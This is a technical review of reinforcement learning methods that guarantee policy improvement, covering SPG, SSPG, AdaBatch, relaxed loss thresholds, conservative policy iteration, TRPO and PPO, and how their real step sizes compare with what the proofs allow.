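Papini and colleagues found that no update lowered J even at large values of δ, where the guarantee is weak (a δ of 0.95 allows 95% of updates to fail). They attribute this to loose bounds and suggest setting δ high in practice to learn faster.

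AdaBatch's stopping rule accounts for much of this safety. Its target is an error bound of 28% of the estimated gradient. At δ = 0.95, Chebyshev's error bound is 1.03 standard errors, so the estimate has to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero. If the error is roughly normal, an estimate that far from zero has the wrong sign less than once in 5,000 updates. The worst-case variance usually overstates the standard error, so wrong signs are even rarer. The policy has only one parameter, and AdaBatch's formula gives a step size of about 0.000016 here, so the right sign is practically enough for an improvement. δ is therefore a poor guide to how often updates fail in this task.

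Replacing the proven range with the empirical one improved Hoeffding's result by 2.06, whereas switching from Chebyshev's inequality to Bernstein's with a proven range improved the result by only 0.39. The proven range is wider because it allows for combinations of state, action and reward that never occur.

Even the best versions needed millions of trajectories. A conference reviewer of the 2017 paper by Papini and colleagues called the results "abysmally bad" if the method was meant for practical use, and pointed to earlier work that achieved high-confidence improvement with hundreds to thousands of episodes. The reviewer still recommended acceptance for the theory, but suggested Student's t-test and asked whether it would improve the policy with high probability while using far less data. SSPG is essentially this idea, extended to several parameters.

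### SSPG on the one-dimensional task

Papini tested SSPG against SPG and AdaBatch in his 2020 thesis. He ran each method five times for up to 10 million episodes of 10 steps, with γ = 0.9, σ = 1, an initial θ of 0, and states and actions between −1 and 1. The description of the test does not give δ.

SPG collected batches on the order of 10,000 trajectories and converged very slowly. AdaBatch was faster, which Papini attributes to its Bernstein inequality. SSPG was clearly the fastest and came close to the optimal θ, which the thesis gives as −0.58. SSPG's batch size fluctuated with the measured variance but stayed below SPG's early on, so SSPG made more updates from the same number of episodes. SPG and AdaBatch steadily increased their batch sizes as they approached the optimum.

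The batch size matters so much because SSPG takes the same short steps as SPG. With L = 1,346, the step size is 0.00037. The measured return rose by at most about 1 during training, from roughly −7 to −6. With a gain that small, moving θ from 0 to −0.58 takes at least about 900 updates, however accurate the gradients are. At 10,000 trajectories per update, that is at least about 9 million episodes.

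The average returns fluctuated from batch to batch, so Papini also computed J from the formula at each value of θ. These curves rose monotonically for all three algorithms, and the five runs were almost identical. This is good evidence that θ moved steadily towards its optimum. By the formula, J rises from about −103 at θ = 0 to −25 at the optimum. However, the formula again describes a different task, with endless episodes and no clipping. This difference matters because at σ = 1 the simulation initially clips about a third of all actions.

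The guarantee does not cover the task in the formula, because the task's rewards are unbounded. At θ = 0 the second derivative of its J is about −62,000, far larger in magnitude than the bound L = 1,346. The curves rise anyway because J has a single peak and θ approached it from one side. A task with several parameters would be a harder test, because improvement would depend on the update's full direction, not just the sign of one number.

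### A hand-picked step size does better

The thesis also includes experiments on a three-dimensional LQR, with three policy parameters, σ = 1 and actions between −4 and 4. Papini again ran each algorithm five times, for about 4 million episodes. SSPG avoided the oscillations that GPOMDP showed at α = 1.3, but it converged much more slowly than GPOMDP with α = 0.13 and N = 100, which also improved steadily.

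An estimate of SSPG's step size explains the gap. The thesis doesn't state γ for this task, so the estimate assumes it is again 0.9. If the printed cost weights apply to the squared state components and the squared action, the reward is at most 2.8 in absolute value, and the squared length of the state vector is at most 3. The thesis's formula then gives L ≈ 11,300 and a step size of 0.000044, about 2,900 times smaller than 0.13.

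A better error bound could not close this gap, because the smoothness constant alone is enough to make SSPG slow in this task. Even if SSPG needed only one trajectory per update, it would take about 2,900 trajectories to move as far as GPOMDP moves with 100.

The comparison favours GPOMDP in one respect, because the thesis doesn't count the episodes used to choose 0.13 by hand, a search that SSPG doesn't need.

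Papini concludes from these results that monotonic improvement guarantees serve mainly to show in theory that policy gradient methods are sound, much like convergence proofs in non-convex optimisation, and are less useful as a practical tool.

### Why SPG overtook AdaBatch in 2022

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* repeats the one-dimensional comparison without SSPG, using the same discount factor, episode length and ranges, and again five runs and 10 million episodes. SPG and AdaBatch both had to guarantee the whole run with δ = 0.05, using the open-ended schedule δ/(k(k + 1)). SPG collected 100 trajectories between checks, and AdaBatch used Bernstein's inequality with an initial batch of 100. J, again computed from the formula, rose monotonically for both, but this time SPG converged faster.

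The ranking changed mainly because SPG now had a smaller smoothness constant. In the thesis, SPG's step size of 0.00037 was close to the 0.0003 that AdaBatch's formula gives for this task. When the steps are nearly equal, the algorithm with smaller batches does better, and AdaBatch's batches were smaller because it used Bernstein's inequality. The 2022 experiment used L⋆ = 200 in place of L = 1,346, which raised SPG's step size to 0.0025. SPG's batches were larger than AdaBatch's for most of the run, but its larger steps more than made up for this.

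*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* reports that SPG's steps were more than 100 times as long as AdaBatch's in most updates, which is surprising because the formulas suggest a factor of about 8. The Bernstein version of AdaBatch shortens its step when the gradient estimate is uncertain. A factor of 100 implies that AdaBatch was updating while its error bound was still well over half the estimated gradient, rather than waiting until the bound fell to 28% or less, as recommended in its theory. Part of SPG's lead may therefore come from the way AdaBatch chose its batches in this experiment.

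In another test, doubling SPG's step size to 1/L⋆ produced a good policy sooner, but the original step size gave a higher J by the end. The article takes this as a sign that maximising the guaranteed gain per trajectory is worthwhile, though the evidence comes from a single task.

It is doubtful that the runs met the conditions of the proof. The article sets R = 1, but with states and actions between −1 and 1, the printed reward s² + a² can reach 2 in absolute value. With R = 2, both L⋆ and ε_δ double, so the same guarantee requires half the step size and four times the batch size.

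The batch sizes are also hard to reconcile with the printed error bound. The article's plot shows batches of at most about 100,000 trajectories. Even for the first update, the printed bound allows a batch that small only if the estimated gradient has a norm above about 12. In the thesis's runs of the same task, the measured return rose by about 1 while θ moved by 0.58, an average slope below 2. Perhaps the 2022 runs used a tighter bound than the printed one, or computed gradients from states and actions outside the stated range. Neither problem makes the observed improvement doubtful, because the constants are so conservative. But the fully rigorous algorithm may be slower than it appears in these runs.

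### Nobody measured coverage

SSPG relies on its region containing the true gradient with probability close to 1 − δ. The experiments could have checked this directly, but the thesis doesn't report how often the region contained the true gradient. An experimenter could fix θ, compute the true gradient from a very large simulation, repeat SSPG's data collection 10,000 times and count how often the region contains it. If the coverage were 95%, this would measure it to within about half a percentage point.

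Rising performance is a poor substitute for measuring coverage, because SSPG's stopping rule can let performance rise even when the confidence region is too small. Suppose the interval for a single parameter were 30% too narrow, so that it contained the true gradient in only 83% of batches instead of 95%. SSPG stops only when the estimate is at least twice as long as the error bound, which here means at least 2.74 standard errors from zero. If the error is normal and the batch is large and of fixed size, an error big enough to reverse the sign in that case has a probability of about 0.3%, so the performance curves would look almost the same as with correct coverage.

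Occasional small declines in J would also be hard to see in the plots. Each update in the one-dimensional test changes θ by a few ten-thousandths of the estimated gradient, and the curves average five runs over a range of about 0.6. The 2017 results include the share of updates that did not lower J, but the thesis has only curves for SSPG.

The LQR is also an easy case for a Gaussian approximation. Clipping keeps every reward within a narrow range, and no rare event is penalized a thousand times as heavily as an ordinary mistake. The policies have only one or three parameters, which avoids the difficulties that SSPG has with large policies. Five runs are enough to show that SSPG learns faster than SPG here, because the runs hardly differ, but they provide almost no information about events that happen once in 10,000 trajectories in other tasks.

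No other group appears to have published a replication of these comparisons, and no one appears to have tested SSPG on a larger task or with a neural network policy. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* adds a cart-pole experiment, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but it tests SPG under a weaker requirement and with an empirical Bernstein bound. The evidence for SSPG therefore consists of the two LQR experiments in Papini's thesis.

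## Asking for a weaker guarantee

SSPG approximates the error bound but keeps SPG's short steps. The alternative is to keep every bound in the proof and weaken the requirement, so that an update may lower performance by up to an amount the user has accepted in advance.

### How much a permitted loss lengthens the step

In their 2020 work on adaptive exploration, Papini and colleagues require each update to satisfy

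J(θₖ₊₁) − J(θₖ) ≥ C

where the user chooses the threshold C. A positive C demands an improvement of at least that size, and C = 0 is monotonic improvement. A negative C allows performance to fall by up to |C| per update, which they call bounded worsening.

For a step along the exact gradient, the change in J is at least α‖∇J‖² − (α²L/2)‖∇J‖². Setting this expression equal to C and solving for α gives the largest step size that the proof allows:

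α = (1/L) · ( 1 + √( 1 − 2LC/‖∇J‖² ) )

The square root is real only if C is at most ‖∇J‖²/(2L), so a user cannot require more improvement than that. The table gives the largest step size for L = 200 and a gradient of length 1, in a task where J must lie between −10 and 10.

| Threshold C | Largest step size | Multiple of 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 (the maximum) | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.037 | 7.4 |
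| −1 | 0.105 | 21 |
| −10 | 0.321 | 64 |

Lowering the required improvement from its largest possible value to C = 0 only doubles the step. Negative thresholds allow larger steps, but with diminishing returns. For large permitted losses, the step grows with the square root of |C|, so doubling it takes about four times the permitted loss. At C = −10, the user accepts a fall of up to half the possible range of J in a single update.

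Most of the permitted loss never occurs in an easy environment. In the cosine example, a step size of 0.16 always raises J, but the proof allows it at this gradient only if the user accepts a loss of 2.4 per update. In the environment built to approach the worst case, the step for C = −0.1 does lower J near the peak, by about 0.03. The bound is the same for both environments, so the user has to accept the same nominal loss in each.

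When the gradient is estimated by ĝ, the rule replaces ‖∇J‖ with ‖ĝ‖ − ε_δ/√N under the square root and multiplies the step size by 1 − ε_δ/(√N‖ĝ‖). Each update then keeps the loss within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Losses that add up

Limiting the loss from each update does not limit the total loss. With C = −0.1, two hundred updates in a row could lower J from 10 to −10 without breaking the rule. A user who wants to lose at most 1 over 100 updates can set C = −0.01, but in the example this makes the step only 62% longer than with C = 0. If the same total loss is spread over 1,000 updates, C is −0.001 and the step is only 9% longer.

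A better way to control the total is to fix a floor. If no policy may perform worse than the initial one, the threshold for update k is

C = J(θ₀) − J(θₖ)

The permitted loss is then whatever the agent has gained so far, which is why Papini and colleagues label this version "budget" in their experiments. At the first update the agent has gained nothing, so the step is the same as under monotonic improvement. Each gain then allows a longer step. Suppose J rises in a straight line with slope 1 and L is still 200. Under monotonic improvement, the largest permitted step raises J by 0.01 each time, so a total gain of 1 takes 100 updates, compared with 18 under the budget version.

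Like any fixed baseline, the budget lets the agent lose everything it has learned. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* proposes a stricter floor, called the milestone constraint, which rises with the best performance so far:

J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ λ · max{ J(θ₁), …, J(θₖ) }

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the constraint requires monotonic improvement, and at λ = 0.9 performance may never fall more than 10% below its best level. This floor never moves down, so losses can't accumulate past it.

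A percentage of J makes sense as a floor only if J is positive. In the LQR every reward is negative or zero. If the best performance so far is −25, then λ = 0.9 gives a floor of −22.5, which is higher than anything the agent has achieved. In this case the article's algorithm sets the permitted loss to zero and falls back to monotonic improvement. A user could make J positive by adding a constant to every reward, but the size of the constant would determine how much loss 10% represents.

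### Paying for exploration

The guarantees so far assume a fixed standard deviation σ for the policy's actions. Ordinary gradient ascent on σ tends to reduce it too early, because random actions cost reward immediately and their benefit for learning comes later. Papini and colleagues therefore designed Meta-Exploring Policy Gradient (MEPG), which adjusts σ to increase the predicted performance after the next update of θ:

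J(θ, σ) + ασ²‖∇_θ J(θ, σ)‖

The second term is the expected gain from a step of length ασ². It favours a larger σ when the gradient is steep, since more noise permits longer steps.

They tested MEPG in ten runs on a version of cart-pole in which the agent can push the cart with any force. The maximum return was 1,000. A fixed σ of 5 was too noisy for the best performance, and with a fixed σ of 0.5 the agent explored too little. Plain gradient ascent on σ always reduced it, and learning diverged unless the step size was ten times smaller. Adding a bonus for random behaviour stopped the divergence but did not do significantly better than a fixed σ. MEPG reached optimal performance from both starting values of σ, though with noticeable oscillations. MEPG has no guarantee. They chose the settings of all four methods by grid search.

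Stably Exploring Policy Gradient (SEPG) adds the guarantee. It alternates between two updates, each with its own batch of trajectories. The first changes θ with σ fixed, using a step proportional to the current σ². The second changes log σ with θ fixed. A given change in log σ alters σ by the same percentage whatever its size, so the smoothness constant for this update does not depend on σ. The proof therefore no longer needs a lower limit on σ, and the policy can become nearly deterministic by the end of training.

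A negative threshold C also allows some increase in σ that would lower J now but help later, which monotonic improvement forbids. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the smoothness constant for log σ is about 2,086. If J falls with slope 1 as log σ rises, a permitted loss of 0.1 lets the agent increase σ by just under 1% in one update, and a permitted loss of 1 lets it increase σ by 3%.

### The results for SEPG

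Papini and colleagues first tested SEPG on the one-dimensional linear-quadratic task, in ten runs with N = 500, δ = 0.2 and an initial σ of 1. Under monotonic improvement, SEPG earned higher returns than the 2013 method of Pirotta and colleagues because it could safely reduce σ, which the older method could not do. With the budget, it learned even faster and reached optimal performance in a reasonable time.

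This is the best result for a relaxed guarantee, and the user did not have to tune the permitted loss because the initial policy determined it. However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because δ = 0.2 applies to each update separately. Over the 1,000 updates (500,000 episodes) in the plots, it allows up to 200 expected violations.

On cart-pole, Papini and colleagues used a fixed threshold of −10, −100 or −1,000, with five runs for each, starting from σ = 5. They set δ = 1, so they ignored the error in the estimated gradient. SEPG oscillated less than MEPG, and it first reduced σ and later raised it again. But even with the sampling error ignored, only a very large permitted loss led to optimal performance in a reasonable time.

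If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, a threshold of −1,000 rules nothing out. The threshold applies to the discounted return, which is smaller (at most 100 with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99), so −100 may have ruled nothing out either. In that case the threshold provides no protection and only sets the step size.

These runs were slow partly because they predate L⋆ and used the older, larger smoothness constant. For a long step, the proof requires permitting a loss roughly proportional to the smoothness constant. At γ = 0.99, L⋆ is 64 times smaller than the older constant, so the same updates of θ could be justified by permitting about 1/64 as much loss.

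### Smaller batches instead of longer steps

The relaxed version of SPG in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* uses the permitted loss differently. It keeps the step size at 1/L and stops collecting data earlier, as soon as

ε_δ/√N ≤ ‖ĝ‖/2 + L|C|/‖ĝ‖

Setting C = 0 gives SPG's usual rule. Under that rule, the batch in the running example contains 52,000 trajectories with Chebyshev's inequality, L = 200 and an estimated gradient of length 1. Permitting a loss of 0.01 reduces the batch to about 2,100 trajectories, and permitting a loss of 0.1 reduces it to 31.

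A loss of 0.1 is only half a percent of the range of J, so the exchange looks very favourable. It works because each update moves θ by only 0.005. Over that distance, even an error twenty times as long as the estimated gradient cannot lower J by more than 0.1. The agent may therefore be following mostly noise. Any progress comes from averaging many short steps, as in plain GPOMDP.

The relaxed rule also stops the batches from growing without limit near an optimum. The right-hand side is at least √(2L|C|) for any ĝ, so for a fixed ε_δ the batch never has to exceed ε_δ²/(2L|C|), which is about 330 trajectories when the permitted loss is 0.1.

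To enforce a floor, the agent also needs J but can only estimate it. The algorithm uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to compute a low estimate of the current performance and a high estimate of the best performance so far, and derives the permitted loss from the two. It halves the failure probability at each check to account for the extra estimation.

### The 2022 cart-pole test

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* tests the milestone constraint on a version of cart-pole with two actions, left and right. The agent earns a reward of 1 per time step until the pole falls, for at most 100 steps. The policy is a softmax with temperature 1, γ is 0.9, and δ stays at 0.2 throughout each run. The article reports five runs each for λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and compares them with GPOMDP at the same step size and a fixed batch of 100.

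Looser constraints learned faster, and the batch size appeared to level off, consistent with the maximum derived above. In the run the article plots in detail, performance never fell below the floor, but GPOMDP, which had no constraint, did not oscillate significantly either. The article concludes that its settings were still over-conservative. The step size explains this. The cart can roll 2.4 units from the centre before the episode ends, so the feature bound M must be at least 2.4, and 1/L⋆ is then below 0.0003. Steps that short left little for the constraint to prevent, so the test shows how much the constraint slows learning but not whether it prevents drops in performance.

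The article is also inconsistent about λ. In its formula, λ = 0 imposes no constraint, which matches the text's description of GPOMDP as the case λ = 0. But for the run with λ = 0.1, the article draws the floor at 90% of the best performance, while the formula puts it at 10%.

Given the range of possible scores, the runs appear to have used λ as the permitted fractional loss. Even a policy that always pushes the cart in one direction keeps the pole up for at least eight steps, so no policy can score below 10 × (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 5.7, and the maximum is about 10. Under the printed formula, the floor for λ = 0.4 would be at most 4, and no policy could violate it. If λ is instead the permitted loss, the three floors are 90%, 80% and 60% of the best performance. At the end of learning, the 60% floor is only slightly above the worst possible score.

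Discounting makes the 90% floor looser than it sounds. At γ = 0.9, a policy that drops the pole after 22 steps scores 9.0, and one that balances it for all 100 steps scores 10. A single update could therefore take an agent from balancing the pole for all 100 steps to dropping it after 22 and still satisfy the constraint.

### Who decides how much safety to give up

Papini would rather relax the requirement than approximate the algorithm, because the user then decides how much safety to give up. He connects this to the Seldonian approach of Thomas and colleagues, in which the user defines unacceptable behaviour and the algorithm must avoid it with high probability.

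The argument counts against SSPG. A user who sets δ = 0.05 in SSPG does not know the true failure rate, and in the crash example nearly every update was in the wrong direction. A relaxed guarantee with rigorous error bounds would still limit the loss in that environment, because it holds in every environment with the same maximum reward.

But the user can make an informed choice only if C helps predict what will happen, and C bounds a worst case that most tasks never approach. If the user sets C to the loss they can actually tolerate, such as 1% of a robot's performance per update, the agent barely learns. To get useful steps, they have to allow losses that would be intolerable if they occurred, without knowing in advance that they won't. Papini and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful thresholds slow SEPG down heavily, and that a good balance requires tuning C by hand. On a real machine,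 this carries the same risk as tuning the step size.

The argument is most convincing for the budget, because someone already using a controller knows what level of performance is acceptable. That floor is meaningful outside the algorithm, and it leaves more room for performance to drop as learning proceeds. But the early steps are as short as under monotonic improvement, and L still determines how quickly that room grows. For SEPG, Papini and colleagues suggest replacing the proven upper bounds with estimates, which would bring back the kind of approximation that relaxing the requirement was meant to avoid.

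## Trust regions and clipping in deep reinforcement learning

The guarantees discussed so far limit how far the policy's parameters can move in one update. This limit suits neural networks poorly, because parameter changes of the same size can have very different effects on behaviour. An older family of guarantees limits the change in action probabilities instead. It led to TRPO and PPO, two of the most popular methods in deep reinforcement learning, but neither method follows the proof fully, because doing so would make learning too slow.

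### The performance difference lemma

An action's advantage A(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π, minus the return that it expects if it follows π straight away. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that these advantages determine exactly how any other policy π′ compares with π:

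J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expected discounted sum of the old policy π's advantages, taken over episodes of the new policy π′, equals J(π′) − J(π). To prove this, let V(s) be the expected return of π from state s. On average, A(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Adding up these terms with their discounts cancels every V except V(s₀), which leaves the return of π′ minus V(s₀). The average of this difference is J(π′) − J(π).

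This identity is called the performance difference lemma. An agent can't use it directly, because its data come from states that π visits, and π′ may visit others. For example, suppose an agent starts in room one, where waiting gives a reward of 0 and pushing a door gives 1. Pushing also moves the agent permanently to room two, where waiting gives 0 and pushing gives −1. The old policy always waits, so J = 0. In room one the advantage of pushing is 1, because the old policy would then wait in room two. But a new policy that always pushes receives 1 once and then −1 at every later step. At γ = 0.99 its performance is 1 − 99 = −98.

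Deep reinforcement learning methods usually maximise a surrogate objective, which combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states:

S(π′) = J(π) + E[ A(s, a) ]/(1 − γ)

Here s comes from the discounted state distribution under π, and a comes from π′. In the example, the old policy visits only room one, so the surrogate predicts that J will rise by 100.

### Conservative policy iteration

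Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way towards a candidate policy π′. At each step, the updated policy follows π′ with probability w and the old policy otherwise. Let Ā be the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the states that π visits, and let A_max be the largest absolute value of that advantage in any single state. They prove that the change in J is at least

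w/(1 − γ) · ( Ā − 2wγA_max/(1 − γ(1 − w)) )

They mention that a two-state example can make the bound exact. The two rooms are such an example, because Ā = A_max = 1 and the bound equals the true change for every w:

| Mixing weight w | Change predicted by the surrogate | Guaranteed and actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.0042 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 0.0101 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | −3.3 |
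| 1 | 100 | −98 |

The best weight is 0.0042, and any weight above 0.0101 lowers performance.

A user who knows only that rewards lie between 0 and R has to replace A_max with its largest possible value, R/(1 − γ). Kakade and Langford also simplify the denominator to 1 − γ. Maximising the result over w gives

w = (1 − γ)²Ā/(4R),  guaranteed gain (1 − γ)Ā²/(8R)

Because the average advantage Ā is at most R/(1 − γ), the weight w is at most (1 − γ)/4, or 0.0025 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee stays positive for weights up to 2w. At the same γ, with R = 1 and Ā = 1, w is only 0.000025.

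The weight of 0.0025 requires an almost ideal opportunity to improve the policy. Suppose the old policy earns nothing, but a single push would earn a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. The advantage of pushing is then 100, the maximum. Pushing with probability 0.0025 per step raises J from 0 to 20, while always pushing raises it to 100. The theorem with the exact A_max permits a weight of up to 0.0101 here too, because the ratio of Ā to A_max is the same as in the first environment.

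Conservative policy iteration also assumes that the agent can start in states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is easy in a simulator and usually hard on a robot. Kakade and Langford make this assumption because a guarantee of improvement helps little if the agent never reaches the states that matter. In their chain of 50 states, an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it gets there, any sensible gradient estimate is zero, which is close to the true gradient in size but gives no direction for improving the policy.

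*Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) tightens the penalty. It replaces the largest change in the policy with the average change over the states that the old policy visits, and A_max with half the difference between the candidate's highest and lowest advantages across states. If the candidate is better by the same amount everywhere, the penalty is zero and the agent can switch completely. Two of the paper's three algorithms also adjust the mixing weight separately for each state or each action. In the two rooms, however, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the best mixing weight is again about 0.0025.

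Metelli and colleagues tested their algorithms on small problems such as a simplified Blackjack. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither conservative nor safe policy iteration has a version that works with approximators such as neural networks and keeps the guarantee for each step.

### The TRPO bound

Mixtures are impractical for neural networks because the agent would have to keep every earlier candidate. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of stochastic policies. They measure the change in each state by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)) over the old policy's actions. For a Gaussian policy with fixed σ, shifting the mean by h standard deviations gives a KL divergence of h²/2. Their bound is

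J(π′) ≥ S(π′) − C · KL_max,  C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

where KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any state and A_max is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never lower performance, because the right-hand side equals J(π) when π′ = π.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the performance difference lemma, which adds up advantages over the effective horizon. The other comes from drift in the states, because a new policy with a small chance of deviating from the old one at every step is increasingly likely to have left the old path. Metelli and colleagues prove that the distance between the two state distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the policies. At γ = 0.99, a 0.1% change in the actions can therefore change the states by 9.9%. If the user knows only the maximum reward R,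 A_max can be as large as R/(1 − γ), which adds a third factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With A_max = 1, C is 360 at γ = 0.9 and 39,600 at γ = 0.99. If the total variation between the old and new policies (half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities) is at most D in every state, the surrogate can rise by at most 2D·A_max/(1 − γ). Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses for a similar bound, limits D to at most √(KL_max/2). At γ = 0.99, the TRPO bound can guarantee an improvement only if KL_max is below about 0.000013. For a Gaussian policy, this corresponds to shifting the mean by half a percent of a standard deviation.

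### How TRPO departs from its proof

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty makes the steps prohibitively small. Their algorithm, TRPO, changes the guaranteed procedure in three ways.

TRPO replaces the penalty with a trust region, a fixed limit on the KL divergence per update. This removes the comparison between gain and penalty, which is the core of the proof. The TRPO experiments all used a limit of 0.01, almost 800 times the largest value that could guarantee improvement at γ = 0.99. With A_max = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.01 in some state, the penalty is 396, but J can only vary between 0 and 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the proof can't rule out even the largest possible loss. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that a limit was more practical than a smaller penalty because no single penalty coefficient worked well across tasks, or even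 throughout training on one task.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the average KL divergence over the visited states instead of the maximum, so the policy can still change greatly in individual states. An average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10 in one state out of a thousand, which for a Gaussian policy with fixed variance is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations. If that rare state is the one where a robot can fall down the stairs, a low average is little evidence of safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that a limit on the average still bounds the worst possible loss in return, but the bound is very large. With an average divergence of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the paper's formula allows a loss of 1,400 if the new policy's expected advantage in each state can range from −1 to 1.

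Schulman and colleagues could compare constraints on the average and maximum KL divergence only on cart-pole, where a linear policy with six parameters made the maximum tractable. The version that constrained the maximum learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved similarly. This is weak evidence about larger tasks, where rare states are more numerous and harder to find.

TRPO also uses estimated advantages where the proof assumes exact ones. The proof has no term like ε_δ for the estimation error, so it can't be used to calculate how many trajectories an update needs. Schulman and colleagues omit this error for simplicity and point out that Kakade and Langford's analysis includes it. In practice, TRPO also uses a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence to find a direction, then searches along that direction for an acceptable step.

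TRPO trained policies that made simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and networks with 33,500 parameters that played Atari games from images. Schulman and colleagues report that it tends to improve monotonically with little tuning. The closest earlier method, which used a fixed penalty coefficient, did well on the two easier control tasks but did not learn to hop or walk forwards. Limiting the change in behaviour was evidently useful, even though the proof does not support a limit of the size used.

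### What clipping changes

PPO drops the explicit limit as well. Let ρ be the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for an action in the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) sets ratios below 0.8 to 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 to 1.2. (The width of 0.2 is a setting.) For an action with a positive advantage, the objective rises until the action is 20% more likely than before and is flat from there on. For an action with a negative advantage, it is flat once the action is 20% less likely.

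The flat part of the clipped objective removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not stop it from moving. All ratios start at 1, so the first gradient step on each batch is the same as without clipping, and a large learning rate can carry the policy far outside the range in that step. Once the ratio for an action with a positive advantage is above the range, that sample has zero gradient and does not pull the policy back, while the gradients of other samples can push it further. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that the KL divergence can therefore grow without bound, and proposes a penalty that applies only outside the trust region. Clipping thus removes the limit on the distance between successive policies, which was the last part of the proof that TRPO had kept.

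Clipping would be too permissive for the proof even if it kept every probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The total variation between the old and new policies could still reach 0.1, 40 times the 0.0025 that conservative policy iteration allows in the most favourable case at γ = 0.99.

### Measurements of TRPO and PPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how much each update changed the policy when they trained a simulated humanoid robot. TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, and PPO also kept it small. But the largest ratio between new and old action probabilities regularly exceeded 1.2 with both methods, although PPO's objective is designed to prevent this.

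They also tested a minimal PPO without the additions found in standard code, such as rescaled rewards, special initial weights and a learning rate that falls during training. Its KL divergence rose steadily, while standard PPO's peaked halfway through training and then fell. Both used the same clipped objective, so the additions helped determine the size of the trust region.

These additions also affected the rewards. The table gives the average reward on three simulated robots, with at least 80 trained agents behind each value:

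| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The additions improved both algorithms on every task, usually by more than the difference between PPO and TRPO. Standard PPO code clips rescaled rewards to a range such as −10 to 10. This addition also changes the objective and can hide a rare disaster, just as clipping returns does.

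Without clipping, PPO did about as well on Humanoid but 6% worse on Hopper and 13% worse on Walker2d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates this result by describing the two versions as indistinguishable. The learning rates that Engstrom and colleagues selected without clipping were also 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO. Clipping may be useful mainly because it allows a high learning rate, but the cause of the difference in learning rates is uncertain because they searched more combinations of settings for the version without clipping.

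*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the assumption that gradient estimates are accurate. Standard implementations compute each update from about 2,000 state–action pairs. The paper compared estimates from that many pairs with a reference gradient from ten million, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was low, fell during training, and was sometimes zero or negative, but the agents kept improving.

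For comparison, SPG waits until the error is at most half as long as the estimated gradient, which guarantees a similarity of at least 0.87. SSPG needs more trajectories than parameters, so it could not make even one update from the data that PPO uses. The policy networks in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments had two layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between these layers alone, while their batches contained 2,048 time steps from far fewer trajectories.

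Policies can still improve with such poor estimates because much of the noise averages out over many short steps, as with the relaxed version of SPG. This averaging does not make any single update safe.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the critic, the network that predicts returns, fitted its training targets well but was off from the true values by about 50%. A more accurate value function would have reduced the gradient noise considerably. Even so, agents trained with the critic as a baseline earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without a baseline.

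Mismatch between the surrogate objective and the true reward is a serious problem for the theory. In experiments with TRPO and PPO, the two roughly matched early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward when estimated from the usual number of samples. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, but PPO's steps still consistently led to lower reward, so sampling error alone cannot explain the mismatch.

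### How far real updates exceed the guaranteed size

Sandhu and Parr (2026) state in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* that at γ = 0.99 the policy must change by less than 0.0025 in every state. They say that TRPO and PPO keep the average KL divergence at around 0.05, which is "at least" 20 times too large. They don't show how they calculated this factor. If they got it by dividing 0.05 by 0.0025, they divided a KL divergence by a total variation. These are different measures, and KL grows roughly with the square of total variation.

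The gap is larger when both values are in the same units. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy, a KL divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a total variation of about 0.126, which is 50 times 0.0025. For other policies, Pinsker's inequality limits this ratio to about 63. Measured in KL divergence, the Gaussian gap is a factor of about 2,500. The value of 0.05 is plausible, since the limits that worked best for TRPO in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13.

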